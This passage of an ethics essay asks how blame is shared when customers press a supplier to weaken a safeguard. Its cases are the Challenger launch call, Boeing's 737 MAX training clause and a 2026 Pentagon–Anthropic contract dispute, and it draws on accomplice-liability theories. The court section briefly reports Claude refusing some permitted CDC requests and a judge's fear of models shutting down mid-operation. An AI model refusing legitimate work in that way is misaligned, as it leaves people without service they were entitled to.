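If the firm offers to double its contract, the provider can still refuse and be no worse off than before. The offer makes the firm more blameworthy, because it gives the provider a reason to agree that has nothing to do with whether the exception is safe. It doesn't make the provider any less blameworthy, just as the size of a bribe doesn't excuse a building inspector who takes it.

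A threat to leave is different, because the provider would lose something it already has by refusing. How far this excuses the provider depends on how badly it needs the account. Losing one large customer among thousands is an ordinary business loss, but most people would judge a start-up's managers less harshly for giving way if they would otherwise have to dismiss half their staff. The customer is free to stop buying, but it is responsible if it uses a threat to do so to press the provider into doing wrong, as the bank did when it gave its provider ten days to drop the laboratory.

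Offers and threats are sometimes hard to tell apart. "We'll renew if you switch off the rule" is an offer if the contract was going to end anyway, and a threat if both sides had expected a renewal. A common test is whether refusing would leave the provider worse off than it could otherwise have expected.

A buyer can also threaten a penalty outside the deal. For example, a customer that is a city government might threaten to block the provider's new data centre unless the provider drops the rule. The city holds its planning powers for other purposes and should not use them to get a better product. The threat also puts the provider in a much worse position than a threat to leave would, because the provider could give up the city's business and still lose the data centre.

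Duress is the extreme case. The Model Penal Code excuses someone who commits a crime because of unlawful force, or a threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. If a robber forces a bank clerk to open the safe at gunpoint, he is responsible for the theft and she has done nothing blameworthy. Threats to a person's money or business don't count. English law doesn't allow duress as a defence to murder, even when the killer's own life was at stake, partly because the victim was just as innocent as the person under threat.

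Contract law is more generous. Under the doctrine of economic duress, a company can escape an agreement if illegitimate pressure left it no practical alternative. But that rule is about fairness between the two parties to a deal, and a provider that gives in to a threat and weakens a safeguard passes the danger on to a hospital outside the deal. So even a severe threat to the provider's business probably only reduces its blame, and the buyer who made the threat is still fully to blame.

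### The night before Challenger

NASA bought the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters from Morton Thiokol. On January 27, 1986, the day before the shuttle Challenger was due to fly, forecasters expected temperatures far below freezing at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between each booster's segments. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and a stiff ring might take too long to seal the joint against the hot gas inside. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

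That evening Thiokol held a conference call with NASA officials at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, later took testimony from the participants. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, concluded that NASA shouldn't launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

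George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, argued that the data didn't support a limit of 53 degrees. Many accounts quote him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context and he doubted Thiokol's people in Utah had heard it. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without one, and that such a rule might ground the shuttle until spring.

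Kilminster asked for five minutes, and the Thiokol staff talked privately for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said it was time for a management decision. According to Boisjoly, Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend launching, and Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. to give the recommendation. A Marshall official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The next morning a booster joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

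The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

It is hard to say what the customer had asked for. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol itself requested the break. But Lund recalled that Marshall had rejected his reasoning and asked him to consider some other thoughts. Like the director who hoped that her AI provider would "show some flexibility", the officials didn't need to spell out the answer they wanted, because a contractor can tell what would please its biggest customer when that customer is appalled by its advice.

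NASA had some grounds for challenging its supplier. Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify his concern, and hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75 degrees, which made it less obvious that cold was to blame. Marshall also had its own rocket engineers. A knowledgeable customer who thinks a supplier has misread the data should say so, and if every such challenge counted as pressure, suppliers would lose informed criticism.

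The specific problem on the call was that Thiokol had to prove its boosters would fail. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the company normally had to prove they were ready to fly. Thiokol couldn't prove they would fail, because earlier O-rings had been damaged and still held. Nobody formally waived a safety rule, but Marshall's questions had the effect of requiring evidence of danger to delay the launch, instead of evidence of safety to go ahead.

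An AI buyer could easily do the same. The buyer who wants the eight weeks of cyberattack tests cut to four might ask the provider what it expects to find in the last four weeks. If the provider has no answer, the buyer can say there is no reason to wait, even though nobody can know what an unfinished test would have found.

NASA had plenty of leverage over Thiokol without mentioning it, and none of the testimony about the call describes a threat to the company's contract. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center suggests that the managers feared losing their position as the only supplier of the boosters, but this is an interpretation, and the commission's finding about a major customer doesn't go that far. Mason told investigators that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to him. Lund, who switched from his engineering hat to his management hat, said that hearing Hardy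 was appalled had made him wonder what he'd missed, so pressure can evidently work by making people doubt themselves, even when they aren't thinking about money.

Without the Marshall officials' urging, Challenger probably wouldn't have flown that morning. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, and Thiokol was objecting until Marshall challenged its first recommendation. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the break.

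The NASA officials who pressed Thiokol knew a good deal about the danger, but they did not pass on the company's objection to the people most likely to take it seriously. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal was damaged in 1985, Mulloy put a restriction on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two senior officials responsible for approving the launch, did not know about the restriction or the waivers, and nobody told them about Thiokol's objection. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if Moore and Aldrich had known all the facts.

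The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident held both NASA and Thiokol responsible. In its chapter on the history of the joint, it found that managers at both organisations had failed to recognise the design flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Holding Thiokol responsible as well seems right, because its managers gave way to NASA's displeasure, which fell far short of duress.

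NASA also wasn't a typical accessory, because it launched the shuttle itself. It got its supplier to withdraw a warning and then did what the supplier had warned against. An AI provider's customer would be in the same position if it pressed the provider to remove a safeguard and then used the model in a way that hurt someone. It would have to answer for both the pressure and its own use of the model.

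### A million dollars a plane

A customer put pressure on a safety decision about the Boeing 737 MAX years in advance, through an ordinary-looking price clause. The MAX was an updated version of Boeing's most popular jet. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down in certain conditions.

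After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had agreed in a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines to cut the price of each plane by $1 million if the MAX required additional pilot training, Courthouse News reported. According to CBS News, a requirement for flight simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under this contract alone.

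Southwest's wish for the clause was understandable. Simulator training takes pilots off their normal flights, and Southwest had thousands of pilots who already knew the 737. If Boeing promised a plane that they could fly with little extra training, it was reasonable to ask for money back if the promise proved false. The clause wasn't an objection to training, and if anything it made training easier for Southwest to accept, since Boeing would pay for part of it.

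Under the clause, the more the MAX seemed to differ from older 737s, the more likely Boeing was to lose the money. Yet the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and decided how much training pilots would need, relied heavily on Boeing to explain what was new about the plane. CBS News reports that, according to the committee, Boeing tried not to present MCAS as a new function because this would have invited more scrutiny and perhaps simulator training. In a passage of the report that Good Morning America quotes, the committee accuses Boeing of failing to classify MCAS as critical to safety and of concealing important information about it from pilots.

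In 2016 a Boeing engineer watched a pilot struggle to keep control in a simulator and asked about MCAS activating repeatedly. Another employee questioned the decision to let MCAS depend on a single sensor. The committee found that Boeing had either dismissed such questions or not investigated them thoroughly.

Southwest could hardly have known about those doubts when it signed the contract five years earlier. But it might have foreseen that a seller who has to pay whenever training is found necessary will be tempted to discourage that finding. An AI provider faces the same temptation when a buyer demands a refund for every added safeguard that slows the model down. The buyer has a legitimate interest in getting what it paid for, but it would do better to also ask for an independent check on the provider's account of the risks.

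The clause was probably not decisive. The committee's summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, emphasizes the "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with its European rival Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing could expect airlines other than Southwest to prefer a plane that needed little training, so it would have had a motive to play down MCAS even if Southwest had never asked for the clause, although the possible loss of $400 million must have strengthened that motive.

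In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 jets from Airbus, after more than a decade of buying new planes only from Boeing. It also ordered 200 Boeing 737s and wanted 100 of them to have new, more efficient engines, although Boeing hadn't yet committed to building such a plane. Until then, Boeing had been considering a completely new design, which would have taken much longer. It decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

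American may well have influenced Boeing's decisions more than Southwest did, but it is, if anything, less open to criticism. Without the rush to match Airbus, there might have been no MAX and no MCAS. American, though, asked for nothing that touched on safety. It wanted efficient planes soon, and Airbus could sell them, so Boeing had to respond. Putting new engines on an old design was not wrong in itself, and Airbus had done the same. Southwest's clause was more closely connected to what Boeing later did wrong, because it attached a financial penalty to the finding that Boeing then tried to avoid.

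Neither airline deserves much blame, and the committee criticized Boeing and the FAA. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that something was wrong with the regulations if two compliant planes could crash within five months.

### All lawful purposes

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented case of a customer pressing an AI provider to drop a safeguard, and the Pentagon went through nearly every step from request to coercion. Much of the evidence is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

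In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were already looser than those for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human in control. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

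That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be terrible, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

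The Pentagon followed this fairly open request with a threat to leave. In February a senior official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that the Pentagon might reduce or end the partnership. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the same standard, "all lawful purposes". The last three had already agreed to lift their ordinary-user guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work. The official claimed that one of them had accepted the full standard, including for classified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

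The official admitted that the Pentagon would have trouble replacing Claude quickly, which weakened the threat to leave. Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the other companies were behind in specialised government work. The contract also gave the Pentagon limited leverage, because it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. These weaknesses may help explain why the Pentagon did more than threaten to leave.

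On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply the model without the restrictions.

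Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during a six-month transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement.

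Anthropic had offered to give up the Pentagon's business, but that wouldn't have protected it from the threatened designation, a penalty separate from the deal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which could be many times what it stood to earn from the Pentagon.

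The threat to use the Defense Production Act was different, and it is hard to reconcile with the threat of a designation, since one treats the supplier as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger. If the government had issued a valid order under the Act, officials rather than Anthropic would have decided whether to drop the company's limits, and they would have had to defend that decision in court and to Congress. A company that obeys a lawful order may deserve some blame for not contesting it, but much less than a company that agrees for the sake of a contract.

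If Anthropic had given in on February 27, and dropping the two limits had been wrong, it would have had a far better excuse than Thiokol's managers, who faced nothing worse than an annoyed customer. But duress would not have excused it, because nobody's life was at stake and the company could withstand the pressure, as its refusal showed. A small company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have had no realistic way to refuse.

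### Two courts and two designations

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company brought challenges in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

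The official justification for that designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation that its contract permitted. Lin found that Anthropic had no way to reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company, and Lin thought this distrust came down to the company's criticism of the government. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's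 Anthropic blacklist*), but she rejected the wider punishment.

On September 25, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the separate designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable, given Anthropic's refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

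A model that has learned to refuse certain tasks could refuse at the wrong moment without anyone at Anthropic touching it, which is a more reasonable worry than sabotage. A similar but much less serious problem had occurred in 2025, when the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix it. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas had stressed that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "black box". But these are reasons to be careful with any advanced model. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, which can't make a model shut down the way a trained refusal can, and lifting them wouldn't necessarily have removed such a refusal.

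Neither ruling has settled the matter. Weinger reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

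### Who sets the limits for an army?

The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier. They didn't have to decide whether the Pentagon was right to want the limits removed, and the Pentagon has a serious case that it was.

In a democracy, elected officials and the laws they pass determine how the armed forces may fight, and nobody elected the managers of an AI company. If a supplier can forbid a use that the law permits, it has a small veto over military policy, and a larger one if the military comes to depend on its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues along these lines for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military can't do without.

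The official who spoke to Axios also had a practical objection, which was that both limits had a large grey area around them and negotiating each use with Anthropic would be unworkable. Michael said in the litigation that the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A military commander would understandably not want to depend on a supplier answering the phone.

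The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what the limits prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he pointed out is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon could sincerely have no such plans and still object to a private company having the power to forbid them, though the denial could also be a reason to accept the limits, since they wouldn't prevent anything it wanted to do.

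I find this argument more convincing for surveillance than for weapons. Anthropic's limit on surveillance rested partly on a judgement that the law is out of date, and updating the law is a job for Congress. Its limit on autonomous weapons rested mainly on what it knew about Claude. A manufacturer who says its product can't safely do something isn't taking over military policy. Thiokol did the same when it advised against launching below 53 degrees, and Challenger's crew would have been better off if Thiokol had stuck to its advice. The comparison is imperfect because Thiokol left the decision to NASA, while Anthropic wrote its view into a contract. Still, any seller may decline to supply a product for a use it believes is unsafe, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

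The democratic argument justifies asking Anthropic to drop the limits, and leaving if it won't, but not trying to ruin the company's business with everyone else. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship in the ordinary way. If Katsas is right about the risk, keeping Claude out of military systems was a precaution, not a punishment. But no such risk could explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude to write its advertisements, which is what Hegseth's announcement implied.

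The Pentagon can't say it didn't know about the danger. The company that built the model had explained its reasons in writing over several months, and Hegseth called them understandable. He may have believed that human commanders and existing law were protection enough. That belief would reduce the blame for the request, but it has little bearing on how he pressed it.

Anthropic kept the two limits despite the demand. The demand was more successful with the company's other limits, most of which it gave up before anyone had threatened it. It was more successful still with Anthropic's three rivals, which lifted their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. They may have been right to do so, since soldiers have legitimate uses for a model that the public doesn't. But if they were wrong, it would be harder for them than it would have been for Anthropic to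 argue that the customer gave them no choice.

In public, Trump and Hegseth blamed only Anthropic, accusing it of trying to strong-arm the military. Lin criticized the government on similar grounds, concluding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company.

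## How blame is divided among provider, soliciting buyer and ordinary buyer

Criminal courts can hold every participant in a crime guilty at once, and one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, although countries differ in how they rank the people who induce a crime and the people who help with it. If blame for a safeguard exception works the same way, the provider can't lessen its own blame by pointing to the firm that asked for the exception. Nor can the firm do so by pointing to the provider that granted it, or either of them by pointing to the subscribers whose money was at stake.

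### The wholesaler's sentence and the neighbour's

In England, the *Accessories and Abettors Act 1861* makes anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an indictable offence (broadly, a more serious one) liable to be punished "as a principal offender". A court can therefore convict a grocer who commits a burglary, a wholesaler who paid him to do it and a neighbour who knowingly lent him the ladder of the same crime. The judge can usually give the neighbour a shorter sentence. But as Kaiserman (2021) points out in *Against Accomplice Liability*, everyone convicted of murder in England gets a life sentence, including a person whose help was fairly trivial.

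Under section 26 of the German Criminal Code, a person who intentionally induces someone else to commit a crime faces the same range of penalties as the offender. Section 27 sets a lower range for a person who only helps, normally reducing the maximum prison term by a quarter. If the burglary carried up to ten years, the grocer and the wholesaler would each risk ten years and the neighbour seven and a half. If the crime carried a life sentence, the neighbour would face between three and fifteen years. Israel's penal law limits a helper's sentence to half the maximum for the offence, according to *The Natural and Probable Consequence Rule in Complicity* (2000), so the neighbour would risk five years for the same burglary.

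Participants who face the same sentencing range can still receive different sentences, because Section 29 of the German code requires the court to punish each of them according to their own guilt, regardless of anyone else's. For example, a judge could give the wholesaler a heavier sentence than the grocer because the wholesaler was rich and vindictive and the grocer was close to bankruptcy.

It makes sense that German law blames the wholesaler more than the neighbour. The wholesaler gave the grocer his reason for the burglary. The neighbour only made it easier to carry out a plan the grocer already had, and the grocer could probably have found another ladder. German law also punishes failed attempts to induce a crime, though only if the crime carries at least a year in prison, and with a reduced penalty. It has no matching rule for someone who tries to help and fails.

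If weakening a safeguard were a crime, the firm that wrote the letter would be in the wholesaler's position, provided that its letter led the provider to drop the rule. A buyer that lent the provider engineers after the provider had already decided to drop the rule would be in the same position as the neighbour.

The subscriber would be in neither position. The German rules cover only people who intentionally induce or assist a crime, and English judges have required an intention to assist or encourage since *Jogee*. The subscriber intended to get better answers. Customers can still be convicted in some cases. In 1951 an English court upheld the conviction of a man who had gone to a concert by a foreign musician who had no permission to work in the country. But the man owned a jazz magazine and had gone to write about the concert, and prosecutors did not prosecute the rest of the audience.

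### Holding the baby

Kaiserman mentions the concert as one of several cases in which very little help made someone guilty of the whole crime. An American court held that a woman could be guilty of theft for holding a man's baby while he took cash from a till. Another held that bringing a bootlegger his lunch so he could keep working was enough to make someone guilty of making illegal liquor. An English judge remarked that someone who hears of a plan to kill and replies "oh goody" could be guilty of murder.

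If the same approach applied to AI safeguards, a customer who replied "great news" on hearing that the provider was about to drop its rule against attack code might be as guilty as the firm that had demanded the change. Most people would find that absurd. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler complained in a 2008 article that the law does not recognize minor accomplices, and he raised the possibility of making trivial assistance a lesser offence.

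Some evidence suggests that the public agrees with him. Kaiserman cites a 2010 report by Barry Mitchell and Julian Roberts on attitudes to homicide law in England and Wales. Most people wanted tougher sentences for murder in general, but nearly 80% thought it inappropriate to charge people with murder for helping or encouraging others to kill.

That figure is less helpful for comparing buyers than it looks. It combines people who help with people who encourage, so it doesn't show whether the public would blame the wholesaler more than the neighbour. Someone might also object to the word "murder" but still want the helper imprisoned for twenty years. The respondents were thinking about killers, not customers who ask a company to relax a rule.

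The blame people receive can differ from the blame they deserve. If a thief uses the firm's account to attack a hospital, newspapers will name the provider, because its product wrote the code. Few people will ever hear about the firm's letter. The firm may therefore escape public anger, but it is no less to blame for a letter that stays private. The subscriber's own feelings are also an unreliable guide. In the experiment with the mice, people were more willing to take the money when they were in a group, but being in a group did not necessarily make them less to blame for taking it.

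### Measuring a share

Kaiserman wants to abolish accomplice liability and replace it with a new set of crimes. A person who helped a killer would be guilty of contributing to a death, not of murder, and her sentence would depend partly on how much she contributed. The new crimes would also apply to people who contribute to a harm without acting through anybody else, because Kaiserman sees nothing morally special about another person's choice intervening.

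This requires some way of measuring contributions, which many lawyers consider meaningless. Kaiserman proposes to measure how close each event came to being enough for the outcome by itself. If events X₁ to Xₙ together caused an outcome Y, the share of event Xᵢ is

P(Y | Xᵢ) ÷ [P(Y | X₁) + … + P(Y | Xₙ)],

where P(Y | Xᵢ) is the probability, in the circumstances, that Y happens given that Xᵢ does.

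Suppose a provider will remove a filter only if it has a reason to and engineers who know how. One customer's letter gives it the reason, and another customer lends it the engineers. The provider could probably have found engineers elsewhere, so the probability of removal given the letter is 0.9. It was unlikely to find another reason, so the probability given the engineers is only 0.2. If we ignore other causes, the letter's share is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the engineers' share is about 18%.

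This result fits the German ranking and suggests that the ranking holds because a motive for wrongdoing is usually harder to find than the means. But it also implies that the ranking fails when the provider is already eager to remove the filter and only one firm knows how. The figures would then be reversed, and the helper would have contributed far more.

The formula doesn't work well for crowds. In the earlier example, the firm's letter raised the probability that the provider would drop its rule to 0.70, while the departure of any one subscriber left it at about 0.50. If each of the million subscribers counts as a separate cause, the denominator is about 500,000, so the letter's share is 0.00014% and a single subscriber's is 0.0001%. By this measure the firm contributed only 1.4 times as much as one subscriber, although it added 500,000 times as much expected harm. If all the subscribers'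 decisions count as one event instead, the letter's share is 58%.

Kaiserman's formula uses the probability of the outcome given each event, not how much the event changed that probability. It therefore counts a probability of 0.50 toward the subscriber's share, though she did almost nothing to produce it. The rise in probability is a better measure for comparing one buyer's letter with the demand of many subscribers.

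Kaiserman thinks an accessory is usually only partly responsible for a harm, because the principal could reasonably have acted otherwise. But a person who leaves the principal no reasonable alternative is fully responsible. On this view, a buyer who compels a provider is more responsible for the result than one who persuades it, other things being equal. German law applies the same rule to both buyers if they induce the crime, and leaves it to the judge to distinguish between them.

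### Lepora and Goodin's formula

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out to compare accessories in a way that covers more than causation. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that an accessory's blame depends on four things, which are how bad the principal's wrong was, how far the accessory was responsible for her own act, how much the act contributed, and how far she shared the principal's purpose. A summary called *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as

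blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on whether the accessory acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or could and should have known, that she was contributing and that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, her responsibility is zero and so is her blame. The bank clerk who opened the safe at gunpoint is therefore not to blame, however much she contributed to the robbery.

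An act contributes more to a wrong if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came close to the wrong in the chain of events, and if it is hard to undo. It also matters whether the accessory made the plan or only went along with it. In a later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin add that contributions differ in how often a person makes them.

To score the two buyers, suppose again that the firm asks the provider to drop its rule against attack code for everyone, so the firm and the subscribers both contribute to the same wrong. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and all the scores are invented. Dropping the rule was reckless, but nobody meant harm, so its badness is 0.5 throughout.

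The firm acted freely and knew what it was asking for, but it may not have known how little protection would remain, so its responsibility is 0.8. Its contribution is 0.4. It proposed the change and gave the provider a strong reason to agree, but the provider still had to decide and could restore the rule later. Like the provider, the firm wanted the rule switched off, but neither wanted anyone to attack a hospital, so its shared purpose is 0.3. That gives

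(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.40.

The table compares the firm with three kinds of subscriber, each of whom contributes 500,000 times less than the firm.

| Buyer | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that wrote the letter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Subscriber who has never heard of the rule | 0 | Almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subscriber who knows the rule may go | 0.8 | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost 0 |
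| Subscriber who hopes the rule will go | 0.8 | Almost 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The first three scores seem about right. The subscriber who has never heard of the rule gets zero because she couldn't reasonably have known she was contributing to anything wrong. The dentist who thought her model was malfunctioning would get zero for the same reason, even though she made a request. The insurer that knowingly rewarded a provider for cutting its tests short would score above zero. If its responsibility was also 0.8 and its contribution was 0.3, it would score 0.12, even though it didn't share the provider's purpose.

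The last score is peculiar because it assigns more than half the firm's blame to a subscriber who hopes providers will drop the rule and chooses her subscription accordingly, though her payment changes almost nothing. This happens because the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by contribution. If she had the same hope but bought nothing, she wouldn't be complicit, since Lepora and Goodin require at least a potential contribution. Her score therefore rises from 0 to 0.24 when she spends twenty dollars.

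I find the leap too large, though one could defend it by saying that she has now acted on a hope she previously only held. A bad attitude can deserve criticism, but the criticism would be much the same whether or not she had a subscription.

An admiring review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* still called the framework "a bit clunky". The exact scores shouldn't be taken seriously. The formula is more helpful for finding out what two people disagree about. One of them may think the firm deserves little blame because he believes that the rule was pointless (low badness), that the firm trusted the provider's experts (low responsibility), or that the provider was about to drop the rule anyway (low contribution). Different evidence would settle each of these beliefs.

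Lepora and Goodin also distinguish accessories from co-principals, who carry out a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. One example, from the summary of their work, is consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. By that standard, a buyer whose engineers planned and carried out the removal of a filter together with the provider's engineers would be a co-principal. A buyer that shared the plan is more like a second burglar than the neighbour with the ladder, to whom I compared it earlier.

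All these scores are provisional, because someone can contribute to a wrong and still be right to do so. Lepora's example is a young soldier in a war-torn country who asked her whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She said yes. Her answer may have made her complicit to some degree, but it may also have protected his victims from disease. A bank that asks for a narrow, monitored exception to prevent a rival's more dangerous request would also have to justify its contribution, and it might succeed with a similar defence.

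### Can the provider pass its blame on?

Lepora and Goodin use a case of coercion to show that the accessory can be more to blame than the principal. Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse, since killing is worse than getting someone to kill. But Jim acted under duress, so Sam, who acted freely, is more to blame.

The older legal view has trouble with such cases. Kaiserman quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's rule that an accessory can't be guilty of a higher crime than the principal. Lepora and Goodin think the rule is confused, because the blame Sam and Jim each deserve depends on how bad the killing was, and not directly on how much blame the other deserves.

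This is why a threat can partly excuse a provider without excusing the customer who made it. Likewise, if a customer merely asks and the provider agrees out of greed, the provider's greed doesn't make the request any better.

I think the threat makes the customer blameworthy and separately makes the provider's choice harder, but doesn't shift blame from the provider to the customer. Suppose a provider loses a $2 million account and drops its rule to win new business. Whether the customer left to pressure the provider or went bankrupt, the provider has lost the same amount and has the same options. Its excuse is therefore equally good or bad in both cases, even though nobody else is to blame in the bankruptcy case.

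The same goes for pressure from ordinary buyers. If a provider was really about to collapse, the claim that the market left it no choice would partly excuse it. But that would be because of how much the provider stood to lose, not because a million subscribers had each taken a little of the blame.

Kaiserman likewise denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided among the guilty. Two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm. If two lifeguards let a swimmer drown because they are playing cards, a third lifeguard joining the game does not make either of them less negligent.

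Blame is a response to what each party did, and each did something different. We might therefore blame the thief, the provider and three firms that wrote letters each as severely as if it had acted alone, even though the hospital suffers only one attack. A critic could object that this is too much blame for one attack, but the objection treats blame as compensation, which five parties can't each owe in full. We should be careful about treating the parties separately only when our response to one also harms or benefits another, as it does with money.

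The subscriber's tiny contribution doesn't grow because a million other people made one, and she isn't answerable for all 400 units of harm that they jointly added. Without a fixed total of blame to divide, the provider can't reduce its own share by pointing to hers, but that is no reason to blame her more.

Blomberg raises the possibility that inducing someone to do wrong increases the total blame. When Stringer told Omar who had killed his partner, he brought about a death, but he may also have wronged Omar by corrupting him, since Omar became a killer as a result. A firm that persuades a provider's managers to endanger outsiders might likewise be to blame for corrupting the managers, but only if they weren't already planning to drop the rule. This additional blame hardly applies to the subscriber, who didn't try to persuade anyone.

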